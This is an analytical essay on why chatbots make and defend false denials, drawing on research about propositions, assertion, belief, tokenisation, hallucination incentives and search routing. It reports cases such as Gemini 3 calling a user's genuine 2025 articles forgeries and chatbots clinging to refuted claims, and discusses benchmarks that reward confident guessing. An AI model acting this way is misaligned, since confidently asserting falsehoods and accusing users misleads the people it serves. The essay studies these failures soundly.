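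Mácha (2026) makes a related claim in *Language Without Propositions*, but does not go so far as to call models' output meaningless. A proposition is what a sentence puts forward as true, so "It is raining" and its German translation express the same proposition. Mácha argues that models represent the meanings of words but have no adequate representation of propositions. Truth therefore cannot constrain what they produce in the way that factual talk requires.

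He calls this the truth representation problem. He distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that nothing reliably marks the true statements in a model's training text, in users' messages or in search results.

Mácha sets a demanding standard for representing a proposition. The model must contain a separate unit that has a truth value, that training or design connects to the facts, and that someone could find and change without disturbing the others. As evidence that models lack such units, he cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model that had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia. After the correction, the model was less likely to answer "Moscow" when they asked for the capital of Russia. If the model had a separate unit for each fact, correcting one should not have affected the other.

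But Mácha concedes that current models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, the lists of numbers on which a model operates. His thesis is then only that models lack separate units that can be edited individually. It is not obvious that a speaker needs such units. Human memories also interfere with one another, and we do not conclude from this that people cannot state facts.

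Mendozza and Søgaard's experiments with probes also suggest that truth has some influence on what large models produce. But the models were only moderately coherent, as Mácha might have predicted.

Mácha also draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret speakers only if most of what they say is true and consistent by our own standards. Mácha thinks models' falsehoods are too pervasive to meet this condition. His claim is hard to reconcile with chatbots that usually get plain questions right. It fits Gemini 3's errors about the date especially badly, because so many of them follow from one false assumption.

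Mácha classifies outdated training text as part of the truth source problem. Such text is the more likely origin of the claims that it was still 2024 and that Eric Adams was still mayor. Mácha's thesis better fits the inventions that followed, such as the "dead giveaways" of forgery that Gemini 3 reported in genuine articles, because he is mainly concerned with claims that appear nowhere in the training text.

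### What an assertion requires of the speaker

A system could produce meaningful sentences without understanding what people commit themselves to by asserting them. G. E. Moore illustrated this commitment in 1942, when he noticed that nobody can sensibly say something like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert something represent themselves as believing it, and this speaker then denies having the belief.

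If that is the explanation, the oddness should disappear when the speaker is not asserting the words. It is not strange for a pupil to read "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and add that she doesn't believe it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, turned this into a test of 12 language models: 11 with published parameters, from three families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They chose 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each. One added "but I don't believe that", another added the harmless "but that's okay", and the third contradicted itself by adding "but it isn't". The models read that a woman called Robin had sincerely made one of these statements, and had to say whether it made sense.

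Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentences did not generally make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words.

The researchers then changed the situation and left the sentence alone. Robin's teacher now asked her to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. The models accepted Moore's sentence far more often in this setting:

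| Sentence | Change in acceptance, with reasoning | Change in acceptance, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| The harmless sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

"With reasoning" means that the model produced working text before answering. Without reasoning, some of the 40-point rise may have come from the classroom setting, which also made the other sentences more acceptable. With reasoning, nearly all of the rise seems to depend on whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them.

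So far the models look competent. Zheng and colleagues next asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. For each situation, a model rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences, including Moore's. Separately, it rated how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said.

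The two sets of ratings should fit together. If a listener interprets a sentence by considering who would say it, then

L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S(*u* | *s*)

Here S(*u* | *s*) is the probability that a speaker in situation *s* says sentence *u*, P(*s*) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and L(*s* | *u*) is how likely the listener thinks it is after hearing the sentence. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the speaker would never say the sentence in some situation, S is zero, so L must be zero too, however common the situation is.

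The models often broke this rule. In one situation, Robin had good evidence that a claim was true, but a feeling made her believe the opposite. For example, she knew the inspection results for a glass walkway but still expected the glass to give way. Most models predicted that she would say the walkway was not safe, and that she would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when they were told she had said the second sentence, many of them considered this situation a likely explanation.

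Zheng and colleagues counted how often a model, as listener, accepted a situation in which the same model, as speaker, would never have said Moore's sentence. The average rates for the four model families ranged from 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning and rose to between 27 and 58 per cent with it.

The working text suggests that the models mostly relied on a rule instead. When Robin's sentence came with no particular setting, the models rejected it in 70 per cent of the traces by naming Moore's paradox or stating that a sincere assertion implies belief. In no trace did they work from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They add that working text may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, and that larger commercial models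 may behave differently.

This is weaker evidence of incompetence than it may seem. Many people follow the rules of conversation without being able to derive them, just as a tourist who has read that guests take off their shoes can follow the custom without working it out. The models were also judging another speaker's sentence, whereas a chatbot in a dispute has to decide what to do about its own.

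A stubborn denial tests whether a system can retract a claim, which requires it to stop relying on that claim. Gemini 2.5 admitted its error about the date but repeated it in the same reply, so it produced the words of a retraction without meeting this requirement. It may have learned how retractions sound but not what they commit a speaker to. Or it may have understood retraction well enough, and the false assumption about the year may have come back. If it can retract claims about other subjects and stick to the retraction, the problem lies with the date.

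### Belief, knowledge and fact

Someone who does not distinguish believing a claim from its being true will also have trouble with assertion. *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) reports that language models have trouble making this distinction. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", because the user has just said so. Even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false.

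Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave this task to ten models with published parameters, using 500 true and 500 false claims. They replaced "believe" with other expressions, 18 in all. With "believe", the models' accuracy was about 28 percentage points higher when the claim was true than when it was false. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

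The reversal suggests that the model may be answering a different question, about whether the user's attitude fits the facts. It would then say no both when a user believes a falsehood and when a user doubts a truth. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. A failure to grasp that people can have mistaken views would not easily explain why the model does worse when a user doubts something true.

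They tested the explanation by adding an instruction about fact-checking to the question. For false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models were right 48 per cent of the time with no instruction, 81 per cent when told not to fact-check and 37 per cent when told to do so. Telling a model not to fact-check can't teach it what "believe" means, so the models must already have been able to use the word correctly in many of the cases they got wrong.

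The researchers also intervened inside the models, reducing the weight each model gave to the claim itself while producing its answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 per cent, and it remained nearly as good at judging whether the claims were true. The effects on the other models were smaller, mixed or absent, so this is much weaker support than the effect of the instructions.

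Nguyen and Salim's results undermine the strongest reading of Suzgun and colleagues' title, at least for this task. The models could often distinguish a belief from a fact but did not do so reliably without prompting. Some errors remained even when the instructions forbade fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed commercial models or longer conversations.

A similar confusion of tasks may have started Abe Gurko's quarrel with ChatGPT, which was supposed to be editing his essay. That could explain why ChatGPT brought up the mayor, but not why it was wrong about who the mayor was.

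### Counting the e's in "seventeen"

Some denials seem to involve one particular word or skill. For example, ChatGPT Voice miscounted the e's in "seventeen" and stuck to its answer even after spelling the word correctly. Many people attribute such mistakes to tokenisation, which breaks text into tokens before a model processes it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe byte pair encoding, a common method that starts with a library of single characters and repeatedly adds short sequences that occur often in a body of text. For English, the library will probably come to include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Each entry gets its own number, and the model receives only these numbers.

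Suppose the method starts with the nine letters of "seventeen". It might first join "e" and "n" into "en", then add another "e" to make "een" and a "t" to make "teen". Similar steps could build "seven". The model would then receive two numbers, say 8,121 for "seven" and 40,377 for "teen", neither of which contains the letter "e". These numbers are invented, and a real system might divide the word differently or treat it as one token.

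A person who sees the figure 17 is in a similar position, because he has to remember how to spell "seventeen" to say how many e's it contains. A model can learn spellings from training text that discusses or lists them, but it has to recall the letters rather than look at them. A model that takes speech as input presumably receives some encoding of the sound, which does not show the spelling either.

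Once the letters are available separately, the count is simple:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | s | e | v | e | n | t | e | e | n |
| Number of e's so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The e's are in positions 2, 4, 7 and 8, so there are four. Tokenisation hides a word's individual letters from the chatbot, which could explain a wrong answer given before the chatbot spelled the word. It can't by itself explain the same answer afterwards, because the spelling put the letters into the conversation one by one.

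The system then only had to count the e's in a list of nine letters and report the result. It may have lost count, or it may have repeated its earlier answer without counting. It said it had just named three e's, but a model can produce that sentence without having counted them.

A failure of linguistic competence is also possible. "Seventeen" has three vowel sounds, each spelled "e" or "ee", so a voice system that took "how many e's" to be a question about sounds would answer three. It would be using "three" correctly but misunderstanding what counts as an e. Such a system should also find one e in "sleep", which has two, and two in "between", which has three.

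This explanation is a guess, and some evidence counts against it. When Husk asked the same model the same question in July, it answered two. A settled misunderstanding of the letter "e" should have produced the same wrong number both times, so the change from two to three suggests an unreliable process more than a consistent misuse of a word.

### What does "current" refer to?

The words "now", "today" and "current" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, when or where. Each has a fixed rule. "Current" roughly means "at the time of speaking", so "the current mayor of New York" referred to Adams in December 2025 and has referred to Mamdani since January 2026. A speaker can know the rule and still say something false because he is wrong about the time.

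In an example from Stone and Stojnić, the rule gives a different time from the one the speaker has in mind. A doctor looks at his watch, which stopped an hour ago at 4 p.m., and tells a nurse to give a patient her medication "in two hours". He has 6 p.m. in mind. But it is really 5 p.m., so his words mean 7 p.m., and a nurse who gives the medication then has followed his instructions. The doctor was wrong about the time, but he did not misuse the word "hours" or the phrase "in two hours".

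A chatbot that says in 2026 that the current year is 2024 could be like the doctor. Or it might consistently use "current" to mean something like "at the end of my training text", in which case it would be wrong about the English word but right about the fact it was trying to state. Its sentence would still be false, because "current" still has its public meaning there.

Gemini 3 told Andrej Karpathy that the year was 2024 and dismissed his articles from 2025 as forgeries. If it had meant only that its training text ended in 2024, it could have accepted the articles as genuine. Like Karpathy, it treated "the year is 2024" as incompatible with genuine news from 2025. Both this and its change of answer after a web search fit a speaker who uses the words correctly but starts from a false premise.

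Pre-training may make this mistake likely. When an article calls someone the "current" president, the word refers to the time of writing. A model can learn from such articles that "current" refers to the date of the text, but it can't learn from them what the date of its own reply will be.

This explanation works less well for Gemini 2.5, which gave the current date as April 2025 and still treated January 2025 as the future. Anyone who commands the words "current", "past" and "future" knows that what happened before the current date is in the past. Bing's chatbot made a similar mistake when it placed 12 February 2023 before December 2022. February comes before December within a single year, so the chatbot may have compared the months and ignored the years. That would be a misapplied operation, which can be explained without attributing to the chatbot any belief about what year it was.

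Even these failures do not show that either system lacked the concepts. A person who has just flown across the date line may mix up "yesterday" and "tomorrow" for an hour and use both words correctly from then on.

### Is the word misused everywhere or only here?

Someone who does not command a word will misuse it in other sentences and tasks. If a system uses the word correctly everywhere else, its false statement needs a different explanation. Wittgenstein observed that certain false statements make it uncertain whether the speaker understands them, and that we can remove the uncertainty by seeing what else he does with the words.

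As in the test for belief, the questions should go to fresh conversations, but here they should use the suspect word in cases where the disputed fact doesn't matter:

| Possible failure | A question that tests it | An answer that would suggest misuse |
|---|---|---|
| "Three" does not mean three | What is three plus one? | Five, as if "three" meant four |
| "E" refers to a sound | How many e's are there in "sleep"? | One |
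| The system cannot count items in a list | How many times does "Anna" occur in this list of nine names? | A wrong number in many different lists |
| "Current" means "at the end of my training text" | Suppose that today is 3 April 1985. What is the current year? | 2024 |
| "Past" and "future" are not tied to the current date | Suppose that today is 3 April 1985. Is January 1985 in the past? | No |

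One wrong answer would prove little, because chatbots' answers vary. Whether the errors follow a pattern matters more. A system that finds one e in "sleep", two in "between" and three in "seventeen" has probably misunderstood the question, counting a double e as one letter. If its errors follow no pattern, it is probably bad at counting letters. If it fails only with "seventeen", neither explanation is very plausible.

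The test can also expose disputes merely about words. ChatGPT's hedged answer about whether the capture of Nicolás Maduro began a US takeover may be an example. People can agree on every detail of a military operation and still disagree about whether to call it a takeover or an invasion. A user can settle this by leaving out the disputed word and asking, for example, whether US forces had flown Maduro out of Venezuela. ChatGPT's denial to Wired was more than a dispute about words, because it also rejected the plain claim that he had been captured.

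The remedy depends on which failure the test finds. A system that misuses a word needs an explanation of the word or examples of its correct use, not more evidence about the disputed fact. If it still misuses the word in new conversations, its developers need to train it further. If the system fails at an operation, they can give that job to something that does it reliably. For example, a chatbot can pass a word to a short computer program that counts letters without error. Without such a program, a user might ask the chatbot to list each "e" with a number, so that the last number is the answer.

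If a system answers the questions about 1985 correctly, it doesn't need a lesson in what "current" means. It needs to know the date.

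## When is a denial a malfunction, and of what?

Anyone who calls a false denial a malfunction has to name what failed and what it was supposed to do. A chatbot that doesn't have the current date needs someone to supply it, but the chatbot isn't necessarily broken. Last year's railway timetable likewise gives the wrong times for this year's trains without being defective.

### What makes a failure a malfunction

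A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. A patient whose heart pumped silently would be fine, while one whose heart thumped without pumping would die. Philosophers disagree about what makes pumping the function.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because of this history, so it counts as defective.

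In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Robert Cummins looked at what a part does now, and explained what a whole system can do by what its parts contribute. An engineer can work out what a valve does in an unfamiliar machine without knowing who built it. This account has more trouble with malfunction, since a valve that contributes nothing seems to have no function to fail at. A defender can reply that we compare it with working valves in machines of the same type.

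Both accounts apply to language models. Training resembles natural selection in that developers keep the parameter changes that improve a model's results. On a history-based account, a model's function is therefore to do what its training rewarded, which may differ from what its developers hoped for. On a role-based account, we can choose a capacity that matters to us, such as answering questions correctly, and ask which parts of the model contribute to it.

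### The network, the assistant and the product

The name "ChatGPT" covers at least three things, each with its own standard for what counts as a malfunction. The trained network consists of the model's parameters and the computation done with them. The assistant is the network in the role that developers have fine-tuned and instructed it to play, as a helpful and accurate source of answers. The product is what a customer uses, which includes the assistant, its search tool, any other models it can call on, and the software that chooses between them.

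The same false sentence can be correct operation at one level and a failure at another:

| Level | Its job | "It is 2024", produced in 2026, is correct operation if | It is a failure if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | To continue text as its training text would | The training text treats 2024 as the present | The context window gives the date as 2026 |
| Assistant | To answer accurately and admit ignorance | The user has asked it to play a character living in 2024 | It presents a guess about the year as certain |
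| Product | To do what the company offers | The user has switched off search, knowing that answers may then be out of date | The company offers current information and the software doesn't look for it |

A mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applies an extreme form of the network's standard. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia lacks. By this standard, a model trained on Wikipedia as it stood in 2024 would be right to call Eric Adams the mayor of New York, and would be hallucinating if it named Zohran Mamdani. This standard alone is therefore not enough for an assistant.

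### Why a good predictor produces falsehoods

Outdated text is an easy case, because the network learned something that was once true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training would lead a network to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

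Their proof compares producing answers with judging them. Suppose someone mixes valid answers from the training text with an equal number of plausible errors chosen at random. We can use the network to sort them, by counting an answer as valid if the network gives it more than a certain probability. A network that sorts badly must be giving too much probability to some errors, so it will sometimes produce them. In simplified notation, the result is

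error rate ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*e* − *δ*

Here *m* is the share of answers the network sorts wrongly, *v* is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and *e* is the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the network gives to the answers it counts as valid and how often those answers occur in the training text. Pre-training tends to keep *δ* small, because a network with a large gap could predict the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

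A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If a network sorts 10 per cent of the answers wrongly and *δ* is 0.01 (both numbers are invented), its error rate must be at least 0.2 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 18 per cent.

Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern, so nobody can work out one person's from another's. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays occur exactly once, a network with only pre-training should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. The exact theorem lowers this bound by *δ* plus about two percentage points when there are 100 million training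 examples.

A network that gets obscure birthdays wrong is doing what pre-training rewards. If it avoided such errors, its probabilities would match the training text less well, so on a history-based account, nothing in it has malfunctioned.

The theorem is much less relevant to the denials discussed here. Training text mentions the year and the mayor of New York constantly, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains only valid statements, and doesn't account for facts that stop being true. Their shorter discussion of distribution shift, in which the questions people ask differ from the training examples, is more relevant. The right answer to "Who is the mayor of New York?" changed between 2025 and 2026, even though the wording of the question stayed the same.

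Letter-counting errors belong to another category, poor models. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either two or three across ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which produces working text before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly found one. The researchers infer that R1 is the better model for the task. ChatGPT Voice is a harder case because it also spelled out its word but still gave the wrong number.

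### Rewarding a guess

Falsehoods are not inevitable once developers start to turn the network into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. In its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

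Kalai and colleagues think assistants keep guessing because the standard tests reward it. They examined ten popular benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave nothing for "I don't know", so a guess could gain a point but not lose one. The tenth allowed partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the threshold is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (Their paper prints 2, but their formula gives 3.) A system that is 60 per cent confident would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. Under right-or-wrong marking, answering would score 0.6 on average.

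| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, right-or-wrong marking | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.8 | Answer |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again blame accuracy-based tests for rewarding unwarranted guesses.

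If they are right, the history-based account gives an awkward result. Suppose a family gives its dog scraps whenever it barks at dinner. When the dog barks, it is doing what the family rewarded, so the mistake lies in the training and not in the dog. Similarly, an assistant that guesses the year would fail the standard its developers announce but meet the one they applied when they tested it.

This is a convincing account of an incentive, but it doesn't show how much that incentive contributes to real assistants' overconfidence. Developers mostly use benchmarks to compare models they have already trained, and training involves many other rewards. Benchmarks also rarely include a user who objects to the answer, so they can't easily explain why a chatbot sticks to a denial.

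The penalty would also do little if the system were confidently wrong. As the table shows, a system that is 95 per cent sure it is 2024 should answer under either rule. Later training may make this problem worse. In an OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they want.

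### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Assistants sometimes admit ignorance, and researchers have partly traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. One group of features promoted replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record", and was active by default when a user asked a question. A second group was active for familiar people and topics, and suppressed the first.

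The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name, so nothing suppressed its default of declining to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppressed that default and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

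The arrangement also failed without any interference. The model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who later argued with Gemini 3, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate some of the features that suppress "I don't know", although the model apparently had no paper of his to name. When the researchers reduced the activity of those features, the model declined to answer.

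This looks like a malfunction in Cummins's sense. The features for familiar names contribute to good answers by removing the default refusal when the model has the information to answer, but here they removed it when the model lacked that information. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers often had to alter the features far beyond normal levels to get an effect, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

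A similar failure might explain the denials about officeholders. "Nicolás Maduro" and "mayor of New York" are very familiar phrases, so they would suppress "I don't know" even if the model's information was out of date. Nobody outside the companies has been able to check this, because the chatbots were closed models.

Not every model works this way. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All the questions it declined concerned events after its training cutoff, and nearly all such questions named a year. It declined none of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. The model seems to have declined in response to late dates in the questions rather than gaps in its knowledge.

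Kazei then altered the model's internal state just before it began to reply. A strong push away from refusal turned 77 per cent of sampled refusals into wrong answers, but left 93 per cent of sampled correct answers correct. A strong push towards refusal made nearly every sampled wrong answer open with a phrase like "As of", yet only 30 per cent of those replies ended as refusals. The push therefore controlled how the reply began, but had much less effect on whether the model could supply the fact. Each sample had only 30 questions.

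This model tries to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Kazei also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, which declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about later events that it couldn't answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after pre-training, and notes that Meta had trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they tended to get confidently wrong. One model can therefore give a false answer because a part failed, while another gives the same answer because it has no such part.

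### Wrong every time or only sometimes

Finding a faulty part requires access to the inside of a model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that anyone can run from outside, by asking the same question in many different words and checking whether the model ever answers correctly.

They use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer given with no expression of doubt, and divide hallucinations into two kinds. In a confabulation, the model answers wrongly in every version of the question they try. In a semantic illusion, it gets the original wording wrong but answers at least one equivalent version correctly. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

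Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on general-knowledge questions, without web search. They used up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several sets of instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks the next token. The paraphrases added no hints. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable results.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
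|---|---|---|---|
| Only ask for an answer | 36% of wrong answers | 62% | 2% |
| Include one version that permits "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The models could therefore produce the right answer to most of the questions they had got wrong, but it is less clear how much this shows about what they know. For the typical question in this group, Gemma apparently answered only about one paraphrase in six correctly, and Llama about one in eight. With so many attempts, some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses.

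The drop in confabulations from 36 to 4 per cent fits Kalai and colleagues' view that assistants guess partly because they aren't invited to abstain. The drop needs careful interpretation, however, because a question left the confabulation group if the model expressed doubt under any one condition, even if it gave a confident wrong answer under all the others.

The two kinds of error respond differently to correction. Kim and colleagues applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. When the instructions just asked for an answer, methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20 per cent of confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside information helps only if it contains the particular fact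 the model lacks.

ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Maduro should count as a confabulation if the model had no search results, since no rewording of the question could put the event into its parameters. Bing's denial that the year was 2023 was probably a semantic illusion, because the chatbot had correctly stated the date. The miscount of the e's in "seventeen" could be either. ChatGPT Voice gave different wrong numbers in July and September, but nobody has published a systematic test of whether rewording the question ever gets the correct answer, four.

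### Errors that come with high confidence

A wrong answer is harder to catch if the system shows no uncertainty about it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call such errors delusions, by analogy with psychiatry. They counted a wrong answer as a delusion if the model's confidence in it was higher than its average confidence in its correct answers.

They measured confidence in several ways, including the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, how often it repeated the answer, and the confidence it stated when asked. The share of errors that counted as delusions depended heavily on the measure. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of trivia questions, it was 25.5 per cent by word probability but more than 60 per cent by stated confidence.

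Larger models made fewer errors, but the share made with high confidence did not fall. When confidence was measured by word probabilities, these delusions made up 20.8 per cent of errors for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 23.4 per cent for one with 72 billion, which made far fewer errors overall.

Xu and colleagues also found that these errors were more persistent than others. Models were less likely to decline the questions when told to admit ignorance, and more likely to repeat their answers when asked to reconsider. Further training to say "I don't know" removed fewer of these errors. Most of the models were small and dated from 2023 or 2024, so the rates may not apply to current assistants.

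The definition of "delusion" doesn't require a disorder, though the word suggests one. A weather forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly accurate will still be wrong on one in ten of the days when she is 90 per cent sure of rain. If a model's confidence varies at all, it will probably make some errors with more confidence than it has, on average, in its correct answers. The resistance to correction is the more interesting finding, though even a sound system should give up a confident answer less readily than a doubtful one.

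Experiments on training data help explain why confident errors arise. Xu and colleagues trained a model on questions about invented creatures and found that each delusion had, on average, 27 similar training questions with the same answer. Removing the similar questions cut delusions from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers. In another experiment, false training answers produced more delusions when they were consistent than when they were scattered. Outdated news is similarly consistent. Nearly every article before 2026 described Maduro as president of Venezuela, so a model would learn this with high confidence.

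Outside information reduced confident errors. When Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 20 relevant passages for each question, delusions fell from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent of all answers, and accuracy rose from 69.3 to 88.2 per cent. Other errors fell by about the same proportion as delusions. Having other models vote on the answers cut delusions further, to 1.2 per cent under the strictest rule, but left only 31.1 per cent of questions with a correct answer. These results fit Gemini 3's change of answer after a web search.

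### The product that could have checked

Most chatbots can get outside information, so a confabulation raises the question of why the product didn't run a search. Columbia Journalism Review explains that chatbots don't search by default because searching uses more computing power and delays the answer. Routing software determines from the question and the conversation whether to search. The companies don't disclose how this works, and it probably changes often.

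Routing can go wrong if the software treats a question about recent events as one that the model can answer from its training. News like Maduro's capture may be especially difficult because a model trained before the event interprets a question about the US invasion of Venezuela as having a false premise rather than a recent answer. If the router relies on that model's judgement, the missing knowledge that makes a search necessary can also prevent one.

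Wired describes the wrong answers about Maduro as "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff. Columbia Journalism Review calls them "a product defect" because the companies advertise web search as the remedy for the cutoff. OpenAI, for example, tells users that ChatGPT will search automatically, depending on what they ask. The Review also objects that Wired's advice leaves users to guess when a hidden system has misdirected their question.

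Columbia Journalism Review's description is better than Wired's, though the two are compatible. People expect old batteries to fail, and they still call the torch broken when it goes dark. Wired's description fits the network, which could not have had information about the capture, but not a product that could have found the news within seconds.

ChatGPT Voice failed in a similar way when it didn't hand the question about "seventeen" to a stronger model, even after Husk objected. Landymore doubts that many users know about such hidden arrangements.

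Whether this was a malfunction depends on what OpenAI designed the system to do. If its engineers meant an objection from the user to trigger a handover, some part of the system failed. If they had never thought of this, every part may have worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. The OpenAI employee's reply that Husk had made a "good point" suggests a gap in the design more than a breakdown, but it is too brief to settle the matter.

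### Do true and false answers arise in the same way?

Sceptics about chatbots' assertions say that the same process produces both true and false answers. If so, it may seem that nothing can have malfunctioned when an answer is false.

Kazei's results give this objection some support. One feature of Qwen3-1.7B marked the opening of refusals, but Kazei searched 32,768 features and found none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that when this model confabulates, it is trying to answer as it usually does, but without having the fact.

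*HalluSAE* (2026) reaches a different conclusion with a similar technique. It links hallucinations to specific features, each with its own pattern of error, such as sticking to a fixed value, shifting a number or confusing two people or things. The two results may be compatible, because a model could go wrong in recognisable ways without a single signal that marks an answer as false. Kazei also warns that the features captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal states, so a signal could lie in the other half.

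Even if no such signal exists, the objection proves too much, because it would also apply to a bathroom scale on thick carpet. The scale may show the wrong weight there, although its spring works and obeys the same laws as it does on a hard floor. The scale still isn't measuring weight properly. Likewise, a network may work as usual while the assistant misinforms someone. In the product as a whole, true and false answers often arise in different ways. For example, ChatGPT used a web search to answer the Tow Center correctly about Maduro, but it had probably not run one for Wired.

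The objection does succeed against the common habit of calling a network broken because it gave a wrong answer. If a network's training text ends in 2024 and nobody tells it the date, its answer that the year is 2024 doesn't show that it is damaged, and searching for a broken part will waste time.

### Finding the level that failed

To find out what failed, an investigator can first read the log, if the company will provide it, to see whether the system instructions gave the date, whether a search ran and which model answered. The investigator can then repeat the question, changing one thing at a time, starting by supplying whatever was missing. If the denial remains, the investigator can try about ten rewordings of the question, then add an instruction that permits "I don't know". Each version needs several fresh conversations, as in the earlier tests.

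| Result | Most likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The denial disappears when the system searches, has the date or uses a stronger model | The product didn't supply what the assistant needed | Change when the product searches or hands over |
| Some rewordings reliably get the right answer | The assistant didn't use information that the network has | Train it on varied wordings, or have it check its answer in a second form |
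| The assistant says "I don't know" once the instructions permit it | It was guessing | Penalise wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance in training and tests |
| The answer stays wrong throughout | The network lacks the fact or the skill | Supply the fact, or give the task to a tool |

Whether a denial is a malfunction depends on what each part of the system was supposed to do. Karpathy had left Gemini 3's search tool off, so the lack of a search was not a product failure. The network's answer fitted its training text. The assistant is the best candidate for failure, because it treated an unverified year as certain and accused him of forging evidence, when it could have told him it had no way to check.

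The denial of Maduro's capture calls for a change to the product. A company could have it search whenever a question concerns the present, but that would make many answers slower and more expensive. It could at least have the product search or hand over when a user says an answer is wrong. Users object to only some answers, so this would add much less delay and expense, and it would apply in the conversations where a chatbot is most likely to repeat a false denial.

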